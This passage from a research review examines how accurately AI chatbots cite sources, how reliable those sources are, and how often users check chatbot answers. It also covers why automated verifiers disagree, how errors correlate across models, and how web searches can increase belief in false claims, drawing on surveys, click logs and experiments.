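The Perplexity figures are hard to reconcile. Its reports averaged about 30 statements, of which roughly seven were relevant. If 97.5% of those were unsupported, there was only about one supported relevant statement in every six reports. Yet the reports averaged about six citations, and at 58% accuracy, three or four of those would be correct. For both figures to hold, nearly all the correct citations would have to be attached to irrelevant statements, which the researchers describe as mostly introductions and conclusions without facts.

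The products probably did differ a lot, but the exact rates deserve little weight. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. The judge's labels correlated at only 0.62 with people's labels on 100 test cases. The researchers also left out the roughly 15% of linked pages they couldn't read, so a claim supported only by a paywalled article would count as unsupported.

### Whether the cited sources are reliable

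Perplexity did much better in a study that also rated the sources. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 on each of five topics. They asked about each claim in six ways. Half of the prompts were written as if by a "fact-checker" who wanted to know whether the claim was true, and half as if by a "claim believer" who wanted it confirmed. They used the assistants' ordinary websites in the second half of 2025, with web search turned on.

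The researchers looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, a database of ratings for about 8,000 websites, and added categories for sources such as government sites and academic research. They then used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported each claim in the answers.

| Assistant | Claims with support | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Chats citing disinformation |
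|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.0% | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1% | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

A small share of bad citations can affect many chats. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per chat, so although only 2.0% of its rated citations went to non-credible sites, 15% of its chats included a disinformation source. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. Qwen Chat rarely cited non-credible sites, but when it did, they supported about 60% of the factual claims in the answer, and a test that checks only whether the cited source supports the claim would pass those claims.

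The user's role made little difference. The share of GPT-4o's citations that were non-credible was 1.8% for the fact-checker and 2.7% for the believer, but the margins of error overlap. Source quality was more strongly associated with whether GPT-5 reasoned for longer. In the 58 of 600 chats where it did, 85.8% of rated citations went to credible sites, compared with 69.8% in the rest. Because GPT-5 switched to longer reasoning on its own, those chats may also have involved different questions.

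The first column of the table differs from citation recall because Vykopal and colleagues compared any passage without its own citation with every page cited in the chat. A claim could therefore count as supported even if the reader didn't know which link to open. The credibility figures leave out unrated websites. A new personal blog like Germain's would probably have no rating, so a false claim based on it wouldn't affect the score.

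The paper also reports the share of claims supported by credible sources. For Qwen Chat's health answers, this share (80.8%) is higher than the share supported by any source (77.3%), which would be impossible if both were shares of the same claims judged on the same evidence. Subtracting one from the other would therefore be misleading.

### How much the "unsupported" rate depends on the verifier

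Two automated verifiers can disagree widely about the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* used MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini to audit Reddit Answers, which summarises Reddit users' comments. MiniCheck marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and GPT-4o-mini marked 11.0%, but only 8.7% were marked by both.

The two models gave the same verdict on 77.6% of claims, mostly by both accepting the claim. Given how often each model flagged a claim, they would have agreed on about 66.5% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.33. The 8.7% isn't quite a safe minimum either, because two models can make the same mistake.

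All of these rates are generous to Reddit Answers because a claim counted as supported if the evidence was in a quoted comment, a listed comment, or one of eight similar comments that the answer didn't show. A user couldn't find those eight by following the citations. Repeating the question may also bring up different evidence. Only 27.2% of questions from large communities produced identical sources in three consecutive runs.

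The two models agreed more on the order of topics than on the rates. Finance had the highest rate of unsupported claims with both models, at 37.5% and 13.5%. It may therefore be reasonable to compare topics or products using one verifier even when the exact rate is uncertain, provided the verifier's error rate is similar across the groups compared.

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, found a similar spread among five verifiers, whose unsupported rates for the same AI-written scientific answers ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They also tested the verifiers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled. AttrScore, a small model, accepted 90% of the good citations but caught only 54% of the bad ones. GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the good citations but caught 92% of the bad ones.

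A short calculation shows how much this matters. If b is the true share of bad citations, c is the share of bad citations that a verifier catches, and f is the share of good citations that it wrongly flags, then:

measured unsupported rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

Suppose 5% of citations are actually bad. AttrScore flags 54% of bad citations and 10% of good ones, so it would flag about 12% of all citations (5% × 54% + 95% × 10%). GPT-4o flags 92% of bad citations and 54% of good ones, so it would flag about 56% (5% × 92% + 95% × 54%). Both results are far above 5%, mainly because most citations are good and some of them are flagged by mistake.

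No verifier flagged more than about 18% of the citations in the real answers, so they must have wrongly flagged far fewer good citations there than in the labelled test. One possible reason is that AI systems often paraphrase their sources closely, which makes support easier to recognise. Whatever the reason, researchers can't correct a published rate using a verifier's error rates from a different collection of text.

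Even the best available model can't be relied on to settle the hard cases. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six language models had an average kappa of 0.67 with one another on whether a source supported a claim. A person then decided the 378 cases on which the models had disagreed. On factual support, the models matched that person's verdicts 43% to 67% of the time, depending on the model.

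Goo and colleagues propose a way to use an imperfect verifier without trusting its verdicts. The verifier scores each citation by how likely it is to be supported. People label a sample of citations, and the researchers sort the scores of the n unsupported ones from lowest to highest. To catch at least 90% of unsupported citations on average, they set the cut-off at the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. If the sample has 99 unsupported citations, the cut-off is the 90th score. The system then flags every new citation that scores at or below it. The method doesn't limit how many supported citations are flagged too, so a weak verifier could leave people with a lot to review. The 90% guarantee holds only if new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones, so a cut-off set on scientific papers may not work for Reddit comments or voting advice.

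## How often users check answers, and how

In surveys, nearly all chatbot users say they check answers at least sometimes, but browsing records show that users open very few of the sources chatbots cite. Part of the gap arises because the browsing records measure how often people check, and someone who rarely checks can still truthfully say they do so sometimes.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots. Of those users, 86% used them to search for information and 42% to get medical advice. The published results include no question about checking answers, so the evidence on checking comes from smaller studies.

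### What people say about checking

In May 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least once a month. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94.7% of them sometimes checked answers, 3.9% never did and 1.4% always did.

The questionnaire covers how often people use each of seven ways of checking, but not how often they check overall, so the 94.7% presumably includes anyone who used one of the seven now and then. One of them is discussing the topic with a friend, colleague or relative, which people also do when they have no doubts about an answer. "Always" may mean always using all seven methods, which would exclude someone who opens every source but never asks a second chatbot.

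The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and reading what other people had written about the topic. The least common were comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was. When asked why they check, 58.5% said they wanted accurate information for themselves, 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing it on, 39.8% wanted to test the chatbot, and 38.9% checked because the subject was important or high-stakes.

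People were less sure of their habits when they rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" averaged 3.41, and a statement about fact-checking only what seems obviously false averaged 3.12. Someone who checks only what looks false would miss a plausible invention, such as a made-up study of 4,200 patients. In the same survey, 19% said they had received no inaccurate answers in the past 30 days, but some of them may not have checked.

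The survey also asked about topics, though not about which ones people check. It asked how important it would be to know when a chatbot is not confident in its answer. Health came first, with 79% rating this as important, followed by legal matters (77%) and financial planning (72%). Everyday questions such as recipes were at 59%, relationship advice at 58% and role-playing or games at 42%. (The paper also includes an experiment with 5,151 people on labels that show a chatbot's confidence.)

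In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users and found that 68.0% said they always verify factual content, far more than the 1.4% in the YouGov survey who always check. But the question was "What kinds of outputs do you always verify?", followed by a list to tick, which assumes that people always verify something. More than a third ticked creative ideas, which often contain nothing to verify, so many people were probably using "verify" loosely. On a separate question, a similar share (67.3%) agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it.

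Pyae recruited volunteers from technology-oriented online communities. Of these volunteers, 69.9% were students and 67.3% used chatbots every day, so the results may not apply to the general public.

### Health advice and news

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that few people who got health information from a chatbot checked it. In May 2024 they surveyed people from several countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the 297 people in the results, 63 had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those 63, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice.

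The survey asked the same questions about other sources. The last column below shows the minimum number of people who followed the advice without reporting any cross-checking, assuming that everyone who cross-checked also followed the advice. For chatbots, 30 people followed the advice and 12 cross-checked, so the minimum is 18.

| Source | Users | Cross-checked | Followed advice | Followed without cross-checking |
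|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49% | 63% | at least 14% |
| Social media | 119 | 36% | 50% | at least 13% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31% | 65% | at least 34% |
| Health forums | 84 | 23% | 58% | at least 36% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19% | 48% | at least 29% |

Yun and Bickmore describe people as more cautious with chatbots than with other sources. That fits with how few people followed the advice, but not with how few checked it. Perhaps people who never meant to act on an answer saw no point in checking it.

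Because the sample included only 63 chatbot users, the true share who cross-check could be between about 11% and 30%. The participants were probably more comfortable with technology than most people. Those who described how they checked a chatbot's information mentioned Google searches and medical websites six times each, papers or books three times, and a podcast once. None of them mentioned a doctor or other health professional, although consulting one was the most common way of checking information from search engines, with 40 of 132 mentions.

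The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its Digital News Report, found that 4% of people across 27 countries and territories said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. The figure was 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These are shares of everyone surveyed, and only 9% used chatbots for news at all. Among chatbot users alone, the share who click through was 42%, according to a figure from the report quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

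Users sometimes click through to a source for reasons other than checking the answer. Among chatbot users who click through to news sources, 51% said they do so because they want more detail. But those who click through were more likely than users of search or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source.

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure from a British survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The survey was part of a study by an association of online publishers, whose members have an interest in showing that AI reduces visits to their sites.

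### What the click logs show

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing records from March 2025 shared by 900 US adults. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a source in the summary on 1% of their visits to those pages and an ordinary search result on 8%. They clicked a result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

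A user who reads the summary and then opens an ordinary result may be checking the summary. Counting both kinds of click, users went straight to a page that might have confirmed or contradicted the summary on about 9% of visits. Others searched again or went to a different website, and some of them may also have been checking. Users ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

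The 1% is approximate because the researchers did not see the original search pages. They repeated the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so some users may have seen a different summary or none. They also recorded only the first three sources in each summary, so a click on a fourth would not have counted.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same percentages but notes that observational data can't show whether the summaries caused people to click less. Agarwal and Sen tested this in an experiment, described in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), and found that the summaries did reduce clicks.

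The largest record for chatbots comes from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), which analysed 409,133 ChatGPT sessions on US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Users went from ChatGPT to at least one outside website in 5.4% of the sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Of the 56,578 households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit to an outside site from it during the ten months.

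Many of the three quarters of households without a click may be occasional users who open a link in about one session out of twenty, rather than people who refuse to open links. The average household had only about seven recorded sessions. If every session had the same 5.4% chance of leading to an outside visit, a household with seven sessions would have a 68% chance of never making one (0.946⁷).

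The 5.4% is also a poor measure of how often people check answers. A user who asks ChatGPT to draft an email may have nothing to look up, and ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, so there may be no links to open. Web search became available to free users with accounts in December 2024 and to people without accounts in February 2025. Over the ten months, the monthly share of sessions with an outside visit rose from about 2.6% to a peak of nearly 6.7%.

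The researchers counted 168,111 visits from ChatGPT to outside sites, or between seven and eight for every session that had any. The equivalent for Google is fewer than two. Either a small number of people opened many pages, or some visits came from sessions that the researchers could not identify, which would make 5.4% too low.

Shi and colleagues could not see what people asked, so they looked at which other websites a household visited within 15 minutes of each ChatGPT session. When these were mostly sites for software developers, 13.6% of sessions led to an outside visit, compared with 12.9% when they were mostly sites for academic research. The rate was among the lowest for reference sites, though many factual questions probably come up while people are browsing them. Some clicks from ChatGPT lead to shops or online tools, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more checking.

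### Nine chatbots and twelve students

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined the sources that chatbots offer and what people do with them. In July 2025 they asked nine systems the same 30 questions about sports, politics, geography, science and literature. The 270 answers contained 1,517 references.

One of two researchers scored each reference from 1 to 4 on how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was, and both then agreed on the final scores. ChatGPT and Claude had the highest average, at 15.48 out of 20, and Hunyuan-TurboS had the lowest, at 11.65. These scores measure the quality of the sources, not whether the sources support the claims they are cited for.

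When the researchers repeated each question five times in new chats, Claude gave exactly 10 references every time, while ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and DeepSeek 2.1. All nine systems placed references within the text, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered over one, so looking at a source usually took little effort.

The researchers then had 12 undergraduates use all nine systems and judge the accuracy of the answers, without giving them any instructions about references. The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were below 25% on every system and highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Even so, most average ratings of satisfaction with the answers were above 4 out of 5.

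It is unclear whether the 12% is a share of references or of answers. If students clicked 12% of ChatGPT's references, at 9.5 references per answer, they opened about one source per answer on average, which would be quite thorough. If they clicked at least one reference in 12% of the answers, they opened a source for only about one answer in eight.

Asking students to judge accuracy probably made them check more than they would in ordinary use. But they may have checked less because they had not chosen the questions and some may have already known the answers, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The study also recorded only mouse movements and clicks on references, so it would have missed students who judged a source by its name.

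A sample of 12 students can show that some people judge answers without opening the sources, but it is too small to show how common this is. If 3 out of 12 people do something, the true share among similar people could be from about 5% to 57%. The sample is also far too small to rank nine chatbots by how much their users check answers.

### Watching academics check

Click logs don't show why someone opened a page or whether they found what they were looking for. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers use chatbots for research tasks they had already planned. Each participant worked for half an hour while thinking aloud and sharing their screen, then gave an interview. The team did not tell them beforehand that it was studying verification.

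Participants most often checked a claim by finding the original source and comparing the two. One participant copied "mind perception theory" from ChatGPT's answer and searched for it in the paper it was describing. The search found nothing until the participant removed the word "theory". Searching for exact words also failed for others, sometimes because the chatbot had paraphrased the source.

Some participants looked up references in Google Scholar to check that they existed, or looked up authors to judge their standing. Others asked the chatbot for sources or compared its answers with a second chatbot's. One did not trust ChatGPT's arithmetic and recalculated an example in a programming tool. None of the participants who used Gemini tried its built-in double-check button.

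These checks often failed. One participant asked ChatGPT for sources three times and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Another, who distrusted the chatbot, rejected a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. The participant had not checked the label.

Checks could also be partial or late. One participant confirmed a quotation, then accepted the next two without looking them up and never went back to the first. Six participants noticed inaccuracies but accepted them without further checking, at least one because the error made no difference to the task. Six said they would check information only when they used it in their own work, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that they may never use it.

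The study shows how people check answers in practice, but not how often. The researchers chose tasks that gave participants something to verify, and the participants were academics, who have more training in assessing sources than most chatbot users. Thinking aloud also misses quick decisions to accept an answer, because people rarely mention a check they didn't think of making.

### Why the figures are so far apart

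A survey can count someone as a checker even if they have checked only one answer. Suppose 95 out of 100 users check one answer in 20 and the other five never check. The survey would find that 95% of users check sometimes, but users would be checking fewer than 5% of all answers. If the same 95 people checked every second answer, the survey result would still be 95%, but users would be checking nearly half of all answers.

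The share of claims that people check could be much smaller still. One estimate based on Joko and colleagues' hand labels was about 19 check-worthy claims per ChatGPT conversation. At that rate, a user who checked one such claim in every twentieth conversation would check about one in 380.

The wording of questions can also have a large effect. The YouGov survey, which found that 95% of chatbot users check answers, listed seven ways of checking. The list may have reminded people of things they had done and encouraged them to count a casual chat about the topic. Yun and Bickmore asked whether people had cross-checked health information from a particular kind of source, and found that 19% had. The surveys also differ in year, sample and topic, so it's uncertain whether wording explains the whole gap.

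People may also exaggerate how often they check. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the Digital News Report, warns that people may not remember what they did, or may give the answer that seems socially desirable. Most people know they are supposed to check what a chatbot tells them, so the second problem probably inflates the survey figures. None of these studies compares people's answers with records of their behaviour, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown.

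The click logs, by contrast, undercount checks because they miss those made outside the chat. Looking for information elsewhere online was among the most common methods in the YouGov survey, but a search in a new tab leaves no click in the chatbot. A phone call to a pharmacist leaves no online record. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on why people check, captures more of this activity by tracking visits to outside pages, including other AI tools.

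Shi and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much checking might happen through search engines. They tracked searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo by 1,008 households that had started using ChatGPT regularly. The number of searches rose for about four weeks, possibly because ChatGPT conversations prompted people to look things up. By weeks 20 to 30, it was about 39% below its earlier average. The households may still have used search engines to check some answers, but any searches they added for that purpose were fewer than the searches they had stopped making.

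## What decides whether a user checks and whether the check succeeds

Leaving a claim unchecked can be a sensible decision. A check takes time and may not find the error, and many errors would do no harm anyway. As a simple rule, checking pays when:

chance the claim is wrong × loss if the user acts on it × chance the check reveals the error > cost of checking

### The rule applied to the ibuprofen answer

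All values in the table below are in minutes, so a loss of 60 means a harm the user would give up an hour to avoid. The numbers are guesses, chosen to show how the rule works.

| Claim and check | Chance wrong | Loss | Chance the check reveals it | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure: quick search | 2% | 60 | 90% | 1 | 2 |
| (d) On sale in the UK in 1969: quick search | 20% | 0 | 95% | 0 | 1 |
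| (e) You should be fine: web search | 5% | 5,000 | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| (e) You should be fine: call to a pharmacist | 5% | 5,000 | 80% | 200 | 10 |

If claim (a) is wrong, the user avoids ibuprofen for no reason and perhaps puts up with a headache for an hour. Since the claim is very likely right, a two-minute search prevents only about one minute of headache on average. The launch date is ten times as likely to be wrong, but that error wouldn't affect this user.

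Claim (e) is worth checking because kidney damage would do so much harm (counted here as 5,000 minutes, or about two working weeks). Both checks are worth making, but the phone call is far more likely to reveal an error because a pharmacist can ask for the user's details. The user doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk, because with these numbers the call would be worth making even if the chance of an error were only 0.25% (10 / (5,000 × 0.8)).

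For an unverifiable claim, the third factor, the chance that a check exposes an error, is close to zero. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the 2019 study of 4,200 patients doesn't exist, and that believing in it would then waste 100 minutes of the user's time. If half an hour of searching has a 1% chance of exposing the error if there is one, the search saves half a minute on average. The claim "It is the gentlest painkiller" is too vague for any search to expose an error.

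Checking these claims isn't worth the user's effort, but that is no reason to believe them. The study is still 50% likely to be invented. The user can make the decision without relying on it, or ask the chatbot for the study's title and look that up.

### Who checked in an experiment with easy access to search

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's answer was on the screen from the start, and each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. For example, when asked which country had the most forest per person, the chatbot answered either Suriname, which was correct at the time, or French Guiana, which is not a country. A button opened a Google search, and people could also use other websites and chatbots. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

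Most people looked something up on ordinary web pages (anything other than chatbots and AI summaries) either for every question (82 people) or for none (63). Only 13% went through all six questions without visiting any page or sending the chatbot a message.

People were about as likely to visit an outside page when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. They visited ordinary pages more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, which fits the first factor in the rule, but they were poor at judging when it had made a mistake.

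The stakes were also tiny. Participants earned £12.50 an hour, plus 10p per question for accuracy. At that hourly rate, 10p is worth about half a minute, so few checks could have been worth the time. The people who looked up every question were probably following a habit or trying to be good participants. Because the reward never changed, the experiment can't show whether people check more when an error would cost them more.

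Only 1% of people's visits to ordinary pages were to pages the chatbot had linked, or about 20 of the roughly 2,000 visits that the averages imply. People evidently preferred the search button, which was just below the answer. A log of clicks on the chatbot's links would have recorded almost none of this checking.

### Trust, familiarity, literacy and warmth

The table shows how the odds of a correct final answer changed when each characteristic increased by one standard deviation and the others were held constant. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so "× 2" means that the odds doubled. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

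| More of this | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | × 1.7 | × 0.7 |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | × 1.4 | × 0.6 |
| Chatbot literacy | × 0.9* | × 1.5 |
| Thinking the question is hard for the chatbot | × 0.2 | × 2.5 |
| Visits to other AI sources | × 1.7 | × 1.1* |
| Visits to ordinary web pages | × 0.9* | × 1.1* |

People who trusted chatbots more were better at accepting right answers but worse at rejecting wrong ones. They were also much less likely to visit outside pages and more likely to send the chatbot further messages, so some of them were asking the chatbot to check itself. However, the researchers measured trust after the questions, and people who had just caught the chatbot in several errors may have reported less trust because of them. Low trust could therefore be a result of checking as well as a reason for it.

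As with trust, people who felt they knew the topic agreed with the chatbot more often, even when it was wrong. A plausible answer such as French Guiana may seem to confirm something they half remember.

Chatbot literacy was people's own rating of how well they understood seven terms, such as "token" and "hallucination". People who scored higher did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more often. Perhaps they were better at judging what they found.

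The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but added emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" These additions had no measurable effect on checking. When the answer was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. *The Decision to Verify* presents this as an effect on wrong answers in particular, but the estimate for right answers was nearly the same size and only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). If the effect is real, warmth probably makes people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Warmth did not significantly reduce people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, possibly because some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's answer picked another wrong option.

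Visiting ordinary web pages didn't improve accuracy, but the questions were unusually hard to check. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflicted and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so someone who searched could easily find a page with the same mistake. Searching would be more likely to help with a question such as when a drug was licensed.

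### Does consulting more AI sources raise accuracy?

In *The Decision to Verify*, one of the headline findings is that consulting additional AI sources predicted higher accuracy across all the answers (p = 0.008). When the researchers split the answers by whether the chatbot was right, the effect was significant for right answers (p = 0.019) but not for wrong ones (p = 0.329), where a check matters most.

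Other AI sources may still help against wrong answers. Their estimated effect was slightly positive, and the data are compatible with anything from a small decrease to a nearly 40% increase in the odds of being right. The two estimates are also uncertain enough that the real effects could be similar.

The researchers also compared each person's answers with one another. People who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more than usual. This casts more doubt on the headline finding, because people who open several chatbots may simply be more careful, and telling others to open a second one might not make them more accurate. However, people may also open more sources on the questions they find hardest, which could hide a real benefit.

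### Checking one chatbot with another

A second chatbot can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

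This makes agreement between chatbots less reassuring than it seems. Suppose two chatbots are each right on 90% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would give the same wrong answer on only about 0.3% of questions, and an answer they agreed on would be wrong about once in 250 times. Now suppose that when the first is wrong, the second is also wrong half the time, and that 60% of those shared failures are the same wrong answer. The results for 100 questions would be:

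- Both give the right answer: 85
- Both give the same wrong answer: 3
- They disagree, and the first is wrong: 7
- They disagree, and the first is right: 5

When the two chatbots agree, the chance that the first is wrong falls from 10% to about 3% (3 / 88). When they disagree, it rises to 58% (7 / 12), which is a strong reason to look further. Even the 3% risk could be too high for a question about medicines.

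Shared errors can be even more common on specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but a user wouldn't have known which model to believe.

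Agreement between models can mislead on questions of judgement too. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose what was going wrong for pupils in 100 maths-tutoring conversations. The models agreed more with one another (kappa 0.76 to 0.78) than with the consensus human verdict (0.52 to 0.60).

Asking the same chatbot again is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models by asking each question 50 times. In 77% of cases involving graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. More consistent answers were more likely to be right, but the relationship was weak. In a smaller test, Anthropic's Claude models made some of the same confident errors.

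Agreement worked better in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which used it to choose between candidate answers to reasoning problems. Agreement between different models was a much better guide than asking one model to judge its own answers, and on one set of competition maths problems it achieved all of the possible improvement. The benefit depended on the models making different mistakes. This may explain why the results differed from those for Colombian law, since a slip in a long calculation is more likely to be random than a popular misunderstanding of a legal rule.

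All these tests compare models on questions with a fixed set of answers or labels, or on problems with one solution. Two chatbots that search the web could also agree because they read the same page. Anyone using a second chatbot as a check should therefore see whether it relies on a different source.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

A user can also give a chatbot a claim and ask whether it is true. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by PolitiFact. The models had to match PolitiFact's rating of each claim, choosing from six options that ranged from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without outside sources, they scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score at most about 0.17.

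Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found relevant sources. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose to 0.90. This mostly shows that the models could use an existing fact-check, which a claim in a private conversation about painkillers will rarely have. The test was also stricter than most users need, because a model that chose "Mostly False" for a claim rated "False" got no credit.

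*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how people use a chatbot's explanations to judge claims. The 80 participants judged claims written to be hard to check. Some saw only the claim, while others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by gpt-3.5-turbo, both the passages and the explanation, or two explanations, one supporting the claim and one opposing it. The model, an early version of ChatGPT, was right 78% of the time.

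| | Claim only | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| When the explanation was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| When the explanation was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Minutes per claim | not given | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The explanation was as useful as the passages overall and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. Presenting arguments for both sides reduced this problem, but people were no more accurate than they were with the passages alone.

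Current models are far more accurate than gpt-3.5-turbo. Based on these figures, people would judge claims more accurately on average with an explanation than with the passages if the explanation were right more than about 70% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, and people reacted as they did to gpt-3.5-turbo's explanations, they would be right on about 84% of claims with the explanation and 78% with the passages. The remaining errors would still be hard to catch, and could be even harder if people trust better models more.

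### Wrong answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. One group worked without AI, while the others saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, half of which were wrong.

People searched the web on 92.9% of questions when they had no AI answer, and on 19.1% when they had an AI answer that expressed no doubt. On questions the AI got right, people who saw its answer were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people without AI. On questions it got wrong, the figures were 33.0% with its answer and 64.7% without. People also took longer with the AI, averaging 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.6 without it.

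The researchers chose questions on which Copilot was wrong half the time, so the overall loss of accuracy doesn't apply to ordinary use. These figures imply that the AI would have helped on average if it had been right more than about 75% of the time. The experiment does show that an AI answer can lead people to skip a search that would have given them a better answer.

Some checks are shallow. Participants who saw AI answers said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for roughly two thirds of questions, but they clicked a link on only about one third. One participant said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

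In a newer experiment with similar medical questions, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) recorded the clicks and searches of 192 Americans who had university degrees and no medical job. The answers came from gpt-4o-mini, and again half were wrong. On a given question, participants who saw no confidence labels had an estimated 56% chance of clicking a link and an estimated 34% chance of searching.

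These people checked more than Kim, Liao and colleagues' participants, but when the AI was wrong, their final answers were right only about half the time, no better than chance. When the AI was right, their final answers were right 82% of the time. They didn't check wrong answers significantly more than right ones, which matches the finding in *The Decision to Verify*. The researchers also tested three kinds of confidence label, and none raised accuracy.

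One participant reported checking carefully with web searches and feeling very confident, yet got half the questions wrong. On average, participants rated their confidence in their final answers at about 4 out of 5. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people would have done better using only web searches.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. The researchers caution that irrelevant sources or broken links presumably wouldn't help.

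### When a search makes a false claim more believable

Searching the web can also mislead people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles to establish which were false or misleading. In every experiment, encouraging or requiring people to search made them more likely to believe the false or misleading ones, by 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points.

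In one experiment, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their rating to true. Of those who had wrongly called it true, only 5.8% changed to false. People who had been unsure were also more likely to move to "true" than to "false". The effect persisted three to six months after publication, when fact-checks had had more time to appear.

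The likely reason is the quality of the search results. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded participants' Google results. People whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites became more likely to believe false articles, while those who saw only very reliable sites did not. This comparison doesn't prove that the results caused the difference, because people who see different results may differ in other ways, including how they search.

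The wording of a search strongly affected whether it returned unreliable news sites. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For one false article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of the searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did.

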